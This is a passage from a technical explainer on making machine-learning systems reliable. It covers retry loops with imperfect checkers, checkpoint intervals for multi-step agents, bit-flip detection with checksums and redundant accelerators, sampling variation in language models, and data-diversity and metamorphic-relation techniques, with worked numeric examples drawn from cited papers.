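| Unlimited attempts, clear and faded invoices | 930 | 70 | 0 | 55% |
| Unlimited attempts, persistent errors and a deterministic checker | 855 | 20 | 125 | 0% |

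Running the model once on each input doesn't distinguish these situations, because the first-attempt results are the same in all of them. The values in the last column differ, and an engineer can get them from a log without knowing any of the right answers. If the checker accepts a much smaller share of second attempts than of first attempts, rejections are clustering on particular inputs, though the log doesn't show whether the model or the checker is responsible.

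### Several checks on each output

Zhao and colleagues study harnesses, the programs that run a language model repeatedly, store its intermediate results and check them. One of their theorems covers a harness that applies t checks to each output and accepts it only if all t pass. The theorem assumes that the checks are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among wrong outputs, and separately among right ones, passing one check makes an output no more likely to pass another. Under this assumption, each extra check multiplies the odds that an accepted output is wrong by p_a/(1 − p_r).

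With two such checks, the equally hard invoices have a = 0.90 × 0.95² = 0.812 and b = 0.10 × 0.20² = 0.004. The share of wrong readings falls from 2.3 to 0.5 per cent, while the average number of attempts rises only from 1.14 to 1.23. Stopping at the first failed check can save some work without changing either figure.

The assumption is hard to meet. Repeating a deterministic check gives the same result. Two different checks may also miss the same mistakes. For example, if the charges and the total on an invoice are all ten times too large, they will pass both a check that they add up and a check that they are positive. If the second invoice check accepts every wrong reading that the first one accepts, but makes its own independent false rejections, b stays at 0.020 while a falls to 0.812, and the error rate rises slightly, from 2.3 to 2.4 per cent.

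Iyengar found a related effect when language models do the checking. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight such judges. A majority vote over repeated checks lowers the precision ceiling if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the basic formula holds even when the checks depend on one another, provided that a and b describe the whole set of checks together and the attempts are independent. An engineer can therefore run all the checks on a labelled sample and count the right and wrong outputs that pass every one, without assuming that the checks are independent.

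### Chains of steps

Agents often work in steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before. Zhao and colleagues assume that an error in any step spoils everything after it. If each accepted step is wrong with probability q, and the same probabilities apply at every step, a chain of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Using the invoice numbers for each step:

| Independent checks per step | Error rate of an accepted step | Attempts per step | A 20-step chain fails | A 100-step chain fails |
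|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 88% | almost always |
| 1 | 2.3% | 1.14 | 37% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.23 | 9% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.29 | 2% | 10% |

An error rate that is tolerable for a single answer can make a long chain likely to fail, so longer chains need more checks per step. Each added check also increases the chance of rejecting a correct answer. To keep the failure probability of a chain of n steps at δ, the number of model runs per step has to grow roughly as (n/δ)^α, where α = −log(1 − p_r) / log((1 − p_r)/p_a). For the invoice checker, α is only 0.03, so a chain 100 times as long needs about 16 per cent more runs per step. For the retail checker, α is 0.26, so the same increase in length requires more than three times as many runs per step, even if independent checks of that quality were available.

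Without a checker, a harness could run the model several times at each step and take the most common answer. Zhao and colleagues construct a family of tasks on which every method of this kind needs a number of runs per step that grows with the logarithm of n/δ. With a perfect checker, each step takes 1/(1 − ε) runs on average, however long the chain is.

### How often to check

If a check is expensive, it may be cheaper to check only every k steps. When the check fails, the harness goes back to the last state that passed, called a *checkpoint*, and repeats all k steps. Let c be the cost of one check, measured in model runs. One try at a segment of k steps costs k + c. All k steps are right with probability (1 − ε)^k, so a segment takes 1/(1 − ε)^k tries on average, and the chain has n/k segments. For a perfect checker and independent errors, the total cost is

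```
T(k) = (n / k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k
```

For a chain of 16 steps with ε = 0.049 and a check that costs as much as one model run, the formula gives:

| Steps between checks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost in model runs | 33.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 26.9 | 38.0 |

Frequent checks cost too much in themselves, and infrequent ones waste too many steps when an error occurs. Zhao and colleagues solve for the cheapest interval:

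```
best k = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c),   where β = −ln(1 − ε)
```

This gives an interval of 4.0 steps here. When ε and c × ε are both small, the best interval is close to √(c/ε), so a check that takes four times as much computation should run about half as often. This changes if the computation for a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers, as it roughly is for a plan validator that simulates each action. Waiting then saves no computation on checks, and checking after every step minimizes the total.

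The square root comes from the Young/Daly model, an older rule for long computations that balances the time spent saving work against the work lost in a crash. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies it to the training of a language model on 504 processors. In two phases of the training, the interval between saves was about three times the optimum. In another phase, a shorter interval of 81.5 minutes brought the total overhead to 1.82 per cent, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72 per cent. The Young/Daly interval is √2 times as long as Zhao and colleagues' interval because a crash is noticed at once and destroys half a segment on average, while a wrong output goes unnoticed until the next check, so the harness loses the whole segment. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) studied these silent errors and placed a check immediately before the last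 save of each cycle so that the saved state was sure to be correct.

People who supervise agents face the same trade-off. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates how often a user should confirm an agent's progress on a 16-step image-editing task. The user should confirm nearly every step if each step is right at most 70 per cent of the time, but only needs to confirm once, at the end, if each step is right 99 per cent of the time.

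Cheap checks at every step can also work together with a more reliable check at intervals. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps, ε = 0.05, a step check with p_a = 0.01 and p_r = 0.05 that costs 0.2 model runs, and a perfect segment check that costs 2:

| Policy | Cost per step, in model runs |
|---|---|
| Segment check every 5 steps, no step checks | 1.81 |
| Two step checks per output, no segment check | 1.63 |
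| One step check per output, segment check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

The policy with step checks alone also leaves a small chance of a wrong final result, which the segment check removes.

### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 steps. At each step, the model had to multiply a number by one constant, add a second constant and keep the last 16 digits. They estimated the error rate per step at 4.9 per cent from separate calibration data and fixed their forecasts before running new chains. They forecast that 44.8 per cent of chains would succeed without checks, and 51 out of 100 did.

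The test of the checkpoint formula used a perfect segment check and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model runs. Of the intervals compared, 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively needed the fewest model runs in total, as predicted. When a check counted as one run, checking every four steps took 24.2 runs, compared with a predicted 24.4. The prediction was less accurate for a single check at the end, which took 2.08 tries per chain instead of the predicted 2.23.

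They then compared several policies on 100 new chains each, aiming for a failure rate of at most 10 per cent. The rule they had fixed in advance chose a check every four steps. This policy met the target at the lowest cost, 25.2, with one failure in 100, exactly as forecast. But the segment check was ordinary code that combined the constants of several steps into one multiplication and one addition. That code can compute the right answer by itself, so the task doesn't need a model. The experiment supports the checkpoint calculations when the check is perfect, but it is weak evidence about tasks where such a check is hard to write.

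A further test used chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next problem. In one setup, the model solved one problem at a time with only the information needed for that step, and a checker accepted or rejected each answer. The model got every problem right in all 70 chains. When it solved a whole chain in one call, it got every problem right in 64. The first setup also split up the work and limited the information at each step, so the gain of six chains cannot be credited to checking alone.

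In the arithmetic chains, the error rate varied sharply from one state to another. Zhao and colleagues report that a single average rate doesn't describe the repeated samples, and that a model that kept the differences between states matched the failures on new chains substantially better. GPT-6 Astra was therefore closer to the mixture of clear and faded invoices than to the equally hard ones. When the model itself checked the candidates, it accepted natural mistakes and mistakes planted by the researchers at different rates, so a p_a measured on planted mistakes may be wrong for natural ones.

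For a perfect segment check, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this variation. If the error rate at every step stays between a lower and an upper limit, including after a rollback, the expected amount of computation lies between the values of T(k) at those two limits. For example, suppose the rates are between 1 and 20 per cent and each check takes as much computation as one model run. Checking a 16-step chain every four steps would then take the equivalent of 20.8 to 48.8 model runs on average. The higher error rates would not reduce accuracy. Likewise, if the invoice checker never accepted a wrong reading, a faded invoice would take nearly 12 attempts on average, but the final reading would be right.

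## When does running the same input again help?

Running the model again on the same input can correct a transient error but not a persistent one. A transient error can come from a brief hardware fault or from variation in the model's calculation.

### How a flipped bit changes an answer

Computers store numbers as bits, and a charged particle that hits a chip can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Suppose a network stores a weight of 3 as the eight-bit number 00000011 and multiplies it by an input of 10 to get 30. If a particle flips the second bit from the left, the weight becomes 01000011, or 67, and the product becomes 670. If it flips the last bit instead, the weight becomes 2 and the product 20, which may not change the final answer.

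Most damage of this kind is harmless. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a neutron test in which an image classifier ran 5,985 times. The numerical output was wrong in 2,932 of those runs, but the predicted class changed in only 46.

Whether an error recurs depends on where the bit flip happened. A flip in a number that the processor holds for a single multiplication is gone by the next run, but a flip in a stored weight stays until the weight is rewritten. In *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Reviriego, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that a large model doesn't fit on the chip and so loads its weights from main memory for every run. A flip in the loaded copy then affects only one run, and a re-run corrects the error.

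Their system uses a small classifier to check the main model's output scores for signs of damage. If it finds any, the main model runs again. If a flipped bit caused the error, the second run is right. If the model simply misclassified the input, the classifier raises the alarm again and the system ignores it. With a large version of the image model CLIP, the classifier caught over 95 per cent of the harmful flips on each of three datasets, but it also caused 10 per cent of undamaged inputs to be re-run. With a smaller and less accurate version, it caught as few as 68 per cent of the harmful flips. This classifier is a learned model, but ordinary code can do a similar job.

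### Checksums over a matrix product

Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices. Take a small example:

```
A = | 1  2 |      B = | 5  6 |      A × B = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |          | 7  8 |              | 43  50 |
```

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this row of sums by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. These have to equal the column sums of the product, which are 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

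Suppose a flipped bit turns the 22 into 86. The second column adds up to 136 instead of 72, so that column contains an error. The code can find the row in the same way. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 41 and 93. The first row of the damaged product adds up to 105 instead of 41. The wrong entry is therefore in the first row and second column, and it is 64 too large. The code can subtract 64 or run the multiplication again.

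The column check is related to Freivalds's test, but it uses a vector of ones instead of a random vector and needs only about a third as many multiplications. If two errors cancel out within a column, the column check misses them, but the row check catches them.

If a bit in one of A's weights flips before the code adds up the columns, the sums and the product will still agree, because both use the wrong weight. A network's weights don't change in use, so an engineer can avoid this by computing the sums once from a good copy of A and storing them.

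*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that applied such checksums to Darknet, a neural-network program that spent about 67 per cent of its processing time on matrix products. The system overwrote the last row and column of the input matrices with checksums. This kept the matrices the same size, so the program ran no slower, but losing the original values slightly reduced its accuracy.

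Checksums can't catch a network's learned mistakes, which involve no error of arithmetic.

### Rollback and retry in Safe-NEureka

Safe-NEureka is an accelerator, a circuit that specializes in running neural networks, which Tedeschi and colleagues designed for satellites. It finds errors by doing each calculation twice instead of by checksums. Its 16 processing elements form two halves of eight. In "redundancy" mode, both halves compute the same *tile*, a small block of a layer's output:

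1. The chip loads the same inputs into both halves. The second half runs one clock cycle behind, so that a single disturbance is less likely to damage both in the same way.
2. Each half multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the results.
3. The chip compares the two results bit by bit.
4. If they match, it writes the tile to memory and moves a saved marker to the start of the next tile.
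5. If they differ, it records an error, returns to the marker, loads the inputs again and recomputes the tile. Then it repeats the comparison.

Both halves receive the same weights, so the comparison can't detect a weight that changed in memory. Error-correcting codes protect the memory instead, and a vote among three copies of the control circuit determines the next step.

The retry takes little time because it repeats only one tile of the layer. In a simple layer with 64 input channels, it takes 150 clock cycles, or 0.3 microseconds at the chip's speed of 500 MHz. Detection adds far more overhead. Redundancy mode lowers throughput by 48 per cent and energy efficiency by 53 per cent, because half of the processing elements only repeat the other half's work. For less critical jobs, the halves can work on different tiles, which reduces the throughput loss to 5 per cent. In either mode, the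 accelerator takes up 15 per cent more area than the unprotected design.

Tedeschi and colleagues compared retrying single tiles with a simpler design in which software restarts the whole job after an error. Restarting halved performance at about 2,000 faults per second, while retrying tiles halved it only at about a million faults per second. *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* (Doran and Veljanovska, 2024) proposes going further and repeating single multiplications, since a long rollback can make a system miss its deadline.

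To test the protection, Tedeschi and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs for each of two kinds of layer, with one random fault in each run. Without protection, 6.5 to 7.6 per cent of the faults led to a wrong result. In redundancy mode, 0.20 to 0.25 per cent did, and the retry corrected every error that the comparison detected. These are ideal conditions for a retry, because each simulated fault occurred only once.

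The benefit also depends on how many of a system's errors come from the hardware. According to figures that Tedeschi and colleagues cite, each bit of memory in a low orbit flips about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times a day, so a memory that holds 100 million eight-bit weights would have 0.4 flips a day. A classifier that looks at one image a second and gets 5 per cent of them wrong makes 4,320 errors a day, and running the same input again corrects practically none of these. In a much higher orbit during an extreme solar event, the rate can reach one flip per hundred bits per day, or 8 million a day in the same memory.

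### When the fault is still there

Memon and colleagues tested a real image-classification accelerator in a proton beam. The accelerator was on a commercial circuit board that ran Linux. It classified images in blocks of 100, picked at random from a pool of ten. After each block, the software reloaded the accelerator's circuit configuration and the model. In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although the pool contained no birds.

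The 39 inputs were picked from only ten images, so at least 29 were repeats. The accelerator had in effect re-run the same inputs many times without recovering. Its answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log showed nothing unusual, and a memory test had passed just before the images were run. A monitor that checked only for crashes and delays would have missed the fault. Memon and colleagues note that counting the predicted classes would have exposed the first "bird", but this check is easy only when somebody knows which classes to expect.

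The fault must have been in something that the accelerator doesn't refresh between images. Memon and colleagues suggest a damaged constant in the network's last layer, a stuck circuit, or instructions that skipped some of the layers. The scheduled reload ended the sequence, but the next block never finished, so it is unknown whether reloading cleared the fault. The test recorded only one other case of wrong answers, three in a single block, and the predictions survive for 62 of the 92 blocks. The test shows that this kind of persistent error can happen, but gives little evidence of how often.

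Each way of recovering refreshes a different part of the system:

| Action | What it refreshes | What can stay corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run | The input and intermediate results | Weights, circuit configuration, operating system |
| Restart the program | The program's own memory | Circuit configuration, drivers, operating system |
| Reload the accelerator and model | Circuit configuration, accelerator memory, weights | Operating system, other memory |
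| Reboot | Operating system, circuit configuration | Lasting hardware damage |
| Switch the power off and on | More than any other action | Lasting hardware damage |

Seven other faults in the proton test stopped the work. Restarting the program cleared two of them, four required a reboot or a board reset, and one cleared only after the operators stopped the beam and cycled the power.

The rule that Reviriego and colleagues use would also fail on the stuck "bird" output. Their system treats a second alarm on the same input as an ordinary misclassification, so it would have delivered "bird" even if every check had raised an alarm. Memon and colleagues suggest occasionally running a test image with a known answer. This can distinguish a faulty accelerator from an ordinary misclassification, because a healthy accelerator classifies the test image correctly.

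If the damage is permanent, retrying on the same hardware never succeeds. Doran and Veljanovska point out that this kind of design has few ways to stop the cycle of rollback and retry, so the device becomes unusable. A device with a second, independent processor could keep running with reduced performance.

Software can leave corrupted data in memory even without radiation. Servers that run language models keep a cache of intermediate results, so that requests with the same opening text don't have to recompute them. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, interrupted the loading of such a cache for one customer. The server's index still listed blocks of memory that the load had never filled, and a second customer's request then used them. In all ten runs, the model's command to another program named the wrong customer. The command had a valid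 format, so a format check would have accepted it. A stricter check might have rejected it, but a re-run that used the same blocks would have started from the same bad data.

### Sampling from a language model

A language model's output can vary by design, even for the same input. The model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the program that runs the model picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one, and at a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable.

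Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this variation to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so even a model that got only one move in 1,000 wrong would make over 1,000 mistakes.

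The MAKER system prompted GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned its move and the new position. The first response to each prompt was generated at a temperature of zero, and any further responses at 0.1.

MAKER used a short program to discard any response that was longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, then sent the same prompt again. The format required a move of three whole numbers and a new position containing every disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted answers, which many systems try to repair, because in early trials the model tended to produce both long and malformed responses when its reasoning went wrong. In one response, the model misread which disks were free to move,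 kept going over the same moves, and hit a limit of 2,048 tokens before finishing its answer.

Discarding hardly changed the average error rate because few responses were long. Those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Discarding had a larger effect on *correlated errors*, meaning several wrong responses to the same prompt. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves for which the first two responses were both wrong. There would have been one or two at most if all moves had been equally hard and the errors independent. There were many more when the program repaired malformed answers and allowed long ones, and strict discarding removed some of these cases. The comparison used only the first two responses for each move, so it doesn't show whether the whole run would have failed without discarding.

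Voting did most of the work. MAKER kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. If each response is right with probability p, and all the wrong responses agree with each other, the probability that the right answer wins by k votes is

```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

With p = 0.999 and independent errors, this gives:

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
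|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

In the actual run, every move was right. Nearly all the cost came from the first three responses to each prompt, since few moves needed more. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Zhao and colleagues found the same rate of growth unavoidable for voting without a checker on the tasks they constructed.

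One move took 18 votes. The model kept reading the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk and put disk 13 on that peg. The top disk was actually disk 2, so the move was illegal. The format check accepted it because all 20 disks were there. A few more lines of code to compare the sizes of the moved disk and the disk under it would have rejected the move. Code alone can work out every right move in this puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose the puzzle to measure errors over very many steps. Their result matters more for tasks where an exact checker is hard to write.

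As in N-version programming, voting fails when most of the answers share a mistake. If the model had misread that list in the same way more than half the time, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win. A loop with an exact checker could still have found the right move.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves. No move went wrong both times. Such a test takes little compute and helps show whether errors recur. If one response in 1,000 is wrong, each run contains about ten errors, and if the same moves always failed, both runs would contain the same errors. But the sample was too small to reveal the few moves that later went wrong repeatedly.

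### Variation that nobody intended

A model that runs at a temperature of zero ought to give the same answer to the same prompt every time. On a busy server it may not, because computers round numbers. BF16, a 16-bit format that is common in language models, has no number between 256 and 258. If a processor adds 1 to 256, the result rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 leaves it at 256. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. The order of the additions changes the total. (Processors often add in a finer format and round at the end, which makes such differences smaller but doesn't remove them.)

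Servers save time by processing several requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers. So a prompt can get slightly different scores depending on which other requests arrive at the same moment. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference decides between them, and every later token depends on that choice. In a run without faults, Zhang and colleagues found that batching alone made the text diverge from the reference at token 30, although the model was reading identical cached data.

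This is a poor reason to expect a re-run to help. It can correct a wrong answer only if the model's top options had nearly equal scores at some point, and the second request may well produce the same scores as the first. Raising the temperature produces much more variation, and the engineer can control how much.

Unintended variation also makes hardware faults harder to detect. Safe-NEureka can compare its two halves bit by bit because both do the same calculation in the same order. On a server where the order changes, two runs can differ even when the hardware works, so a mismatch doesn't prove a fault. A checksum over rounded numbers also has to allow for small differences, so it misses errors smaller than that allowance.

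### Deterministic models

The position network in the aircraft example has none of this variation if it handles one image at a time, always adds numbers in the same order and makes no random choices. On healthy hardware, running it again on a rejected image therefore doesn't help, because it produces the same output.

A single re-run can still be a useful test of the hardware. If the two estimates differ, something disturbed one of the runs. If they are identical, a third run on that image is pointless, and the system has to change the input or use its fallback.

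## When does changing the input help?

A model that always gets one image wrong may get a slightly different image of the same scene right. In *Data Diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1986) proposed using the same possibility in ordinary software. They observed that faults often cause failures only in special cases, and that some programs can take the same problem in many logically equivalent forms. A program that fails on one form may therefore succeed on another. Data diversity can run a single program on several inputs, whereas recovery blocks and N-version programming need several programs.

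### Escaping a failure region

Suppose a program calculates how close a straight flight path will pass to a radio mast. It uses the slope of the path, which is the distance north divided by the distance east. A path due north has no distance east, so the program would divide by zero. The programmer added a careless guard against this, and the program gives a wrong answer for every heading within 0.1 degrees of north.

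A program's *failure region* is the set of inputs on which it fails. In this example, the region is a strip of headings 0.2 degrees wide. Rotating the whole map by 30 degrees moves the heading out of that strip without changing the distance between the path and the mast, so the program now gives the right answer.

This rotation is an *exact* re-expression because it doesn't change the right answer. An *approximate* re-expression may change it a little. If surveyors know the mast's position only to within five metres, moving the mast by one metre in the input changes the answer by at most one metre, which is less than the existing uncertainty. An approximate re-expression can move the input only as far as the application tolerates, whereas an exact one can move it a long way.

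The size of the change matters because the input has to get out of the failure region. Suppose the system rotates the map by a random angle, up to some limit in either direction, and the failing headings are spread evenly over the region. Simple geometry then gives the chance that the rotated input still fails:

| Width of the failure region | Largest rotation | Chance of failing again |
|---|---|---|
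| 0.2 degrees | 0.2 degrees | 50% |
| 0.2 degrees | 1 degree | 10% |
| 20 degrees | 1 degree | 97.5% |
| 20 degrees | 40 degrees | 25% |

In the third row, 90 per cent of the failing headings lie more than one degree from either edge of the region, so rotating the original map by up to one degree can't move them out of it, however many times the system retries. The designer can't choose the rotation to fit the region either, because that requires knowing where the program fails, and a designer who knew that would fix the program instead.

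In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) examined the failure regions of some experimental programs in a pilot study and described two ways to use re-expression. One is the retry block, the counterpart of the recovery block. In the mast example, the acceptance test might reject any closest approach that is farther from the mast than the path's starting point is. The system would then rotate the map and run the program again.

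If the answer were a position instead of a distance, the system would also have to rotate it back. The scheme still helps only when the acceptance test rejects a wrong answer. An answer that is too small would pass this test, so the system would never try a second map.

The other design, *N-copy programming*, runs copies of the program on several forms of the input and takes a vote. It needs no acceptance test, but after an approximate re-expression the voter must treat slightly different answers as equal. It also runs every copy every time, whereas a retry block runs the program again only after a rejection. Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc, in *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems*, note that comparing a learned model's predictions on several inputs adds costs and considerable processing overhead.

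Differences between the outputs can also be used just to detect errors. Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991), in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, put faults into several pieces of commercial software and looked for unexpected differences between outputs for related inputs. They concluded that this can detect errors effectively. Their result concerns planted faults and doesn't show how often a second input gives the right answer.

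### How often the second input fails too

Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, applies the idea to learned models. The important quantity is β, the probability that the model is wrong on a second input given that it was wrong on the first. Both outputs are then wrong with probability

```
ε × β
```

If the errors are independent, β equals ε, the error rate per attempt. If they always occur together, β is 1 and the second input is useless. Machida illustrates the formula with a hypothetical example in which ε is 0.2 and β is 0.4, so both outputs are wrong 8 per cent of the time. If two different models shared half of their errors, both would be wrong 10 per cent of the time when given the same input, and 6 per cent of the time when each was given its own.

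These figures count the system as right whenever at least one output is right, so the system can reach them only if it has a way to pick the right output. With a perfect checker, it would deliver a right answer in 92 per cent of cases. Suppose instead that the system has no checker and delivers an answer only when the two outputs agree. If the second input is on average as hard as the first, both outputs are right in 68 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 8 per cent. If wrong outputs always agree, 8 of every 76 delivered answers are wrong, and the system delivers nothing in 24 per cent of cases.

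The invoice example shows what β does in a loop with an imperfect checker. Of 1,000 invoices, the checker rejected 125 readings, 80 wrong and 45 right. Suppose the model is deterministic and the system brightens each rejected scan before the second attempt. Let β be 0.4, let the average error rate on brightened scans stay at 10 per cent, and let the checker's error probabilities apply afresh:

| | Right on second attempt | Wrong on second attempt |
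|---|---|---|
| First reading wrong (80) | 48 | 32 |
| First reading right (45) | 42 | 3 |
| Total (125) | 90 | 35 |
| Accepted by the checker | about 86 | 7 |

The second attempt answers about 92 invoices that would otherwise have gone to the fallback. About 8 per cent of these answers are wrong, compared with 2.3 per cent of those accepted on the first attempt.

A badly chosen change does much worse. Suppose brightening bleaches faint print, so that β is 0.9 and the model misreads one in five of the invoices it had read correctly. The second attempt then produces 81 wrong readings and 44 right ones. The checker accepts about 16 of the wrong readings and 42 of the right ones, so 28 per cent of the answers gained by the second attempt are wrong.

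An engineer can estimate both effects before deployment, using a labelled sample. Changing each input that the model gets wrong and counting how many still fail gives β. Changing the inputs that the model gets right and counting how many now fail shows how much damage the change does.

### Changes that suit learned models

For a learned model, designers can't usually prove that a change preserves the right answer. They have to rely on knowing the task. Some common changes for an object detector or a language model are:

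| Change | Effect on the right answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add slight noise to an image | None | The noise hides a small or distant object |
| Shift the image by 20 pixels | Every box moves by 20 pixels | The shift cuts off an object at the edge |
| Use a second camera | Boxes move by an amount that depends on distance | Something blocks the second camera's view |
| Use the next video frame | Boxes move slightly | An object has entered or left the scene |
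| Reword a prompt | None | The new wording asks something different |

It is easy to change a request's meaning by accident when rewording it. If "List the customers with at least five orders" becomes "List the customers with more than five orders", the new list leaves out anyone with exactly five. A checker that only tests whether the listed customers exist would accept either list.

Another option, a form of *input repair*, is to replace the rejected input with a similar one from a stored collection and use the model's output for the replacement. This can work for a classifier if both images show the same kind of object. It would fail for the aircraft's position network, because two fields that look almost identical may be many kilometres apart.

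### Relations between outputs

A *metamorphic relation* is a property that must hold between related inputs and their outputs. The concept comes from software testing, where it helps when nobody knows the right output for a single input. For example, if you shift an image 20 pixels to the right, an object detector's boxes should also shift 20 pixels to the right. If they don't, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the relation doesn't show which.

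A third output can settle this under certain conditions. Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues (2025), in *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance*, illustrate it with three differently written programs that compute sines. One receives an angle x, the second 180° − x and the third 180° + x. The first two outputs should be equal, and the third should have the same size but the opposite sign. For an angle of 30 degrees, whose sine is 0.5, the system would reason as follows:

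| Outputs | First equals second? | First is minus the third? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | Yes | Yes | All are right |
| 0.5, 0.6, −0.5 | No | Yes | The second is wrong |
| 0.5, 0.5, −0.6 | Yes | No | The third is wrong |
| 0.6, 0.5, −0.5 | No | No | The first is wrong |

In the last case, the system derives the answer from another program's output. It can use the second program's 0.5 directly or reverse the sign of the third program's answer. No output has to pass its own acceptance test.

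The verdicts are valid only if at most one output is wrong. To tolerate up to f wrong outputs, Di Giandomenico and colleagues use 2f + 1 programs and a relation between every pair, so tolerating three wrong outputs requires seven programs and 21 relations. They use the term *false verification* for cases where two wrong outputs satisfy the relation between them.

False verifications are a particular danger when one program handles all the inputs. If a single program returned every sine 20 per cent too large, the outputs would be 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6. Both relations would hold, so the system would deliver 0.6. Di Giandomenico and colleagues mention two earlier proposals for metamorphic fault tolerance, at least one of which uses copies of a single program. Their own design for related inputs still uses different programs. They compare their designs with N-version programming by how much it would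 cost an attacker to defeat each one. They don't measure how many of a model's natural mistakes the designs would correct.

They also sketch an example with a support vector machine, a type of classifier that scores an image by comparing it with each of its training images. One relation predicts how the score changes when the system adds a training image to the input, pixel by pixel. As printed, the relation accounts for the change in only one comparison, but adding the image affects the others too, so a working classifier would normally violate the relation and cause a false alarm.

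Even a corrected version would test only the arithmetic. A classifier that labels a cat as a dog would still satisfy the relation if it calculated its scores correctly. To expose a learned mistake, a relation must depend on what the picture shows, such as the rule that a car is still a car when it is shifted within the frame.

### Comparing instead of checking

Most published work on changing the inputs to learned models compares the outputs with each other and has no separate checker. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* starts from systems that, like Safe-NEureka, compare redundant results bit by bit. It proposes giving each copy of the model a slightly different input, for example by adding a little random noise, and comparing what the outputs mean. Two outputs still agree if their boxes around a pedestrian are two pixels apart, but not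 if only one copy finds the pedestrian.

Changing the input can reveal some of the model's own errors as well as hardware faults. If two copies disagree, the system can detect only that something is wrong, but with three it can take a majority. The comparison has to be looser, so a hardware fault that moves a box by two pixels goes unnoticed. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center has released its tool for changing images and video, *Safexplain DIVRED*, so that others can repeat the work.

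*DiverseAV*, the system in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, is designed to detect random hardware faults by comparing the decisions of two copies of a self-driving car's software. The car's sensor data change little from one moment to the next, so the system can easily give the copies slightly different inputs and still expect similar decisions. If both copies overlook the same cyclist because of how the network learned, their decisions match and the system raises no alarm.

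Re-running a model on changed inputs can also produce a score for a single output. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) alters the objects that a detector has found and measures how much the detection scores vary. In tests with the YOLOv8 detector on driving images, this uncertainty was higher for false detections than for true ones. The method uses the uncertainty as a check, to filter out false detections and recover missed objects.

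*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a similar defence for language-model agents that operate a computer. The defence allows for errors in the information that the agent's functions return about their surroundings, and repeats a query with a changed prompt, another form of input or a different model. The paper likens this to data diversity. The comparison fits best when only the prompt or the form of input changes, because the same model then answers both versions.

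As in any vote, a mistake that survives the change looks like a right answer in all of these comparisons.

### Five cameras or five detectors

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much different inputs and different models can each contribute. They drove a car through one town in the driving simulator CARLA with five forward-facing cameras, one in the centre and the others 30 and 60 centimetres to either side. Each camera took 2,000 images.

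In one arrangement, the same detector, YOLOv8n, processed up to five camera views. In the other, up to five different detectors processed the centre view. The table shows two measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of possible errors that at least one of the outputs avoids, averaged over the images. It counts both real objects and false detections, and shows how well the system could do if something always picked the right output.
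- The *vote score* is the mean average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy from 0 to 1, when the system keeps each detection that at least half of the outputs contain.

| Outputs combined | Coverage, camera views | Coverage, detectors | Vote score, camera views | Vote score, detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
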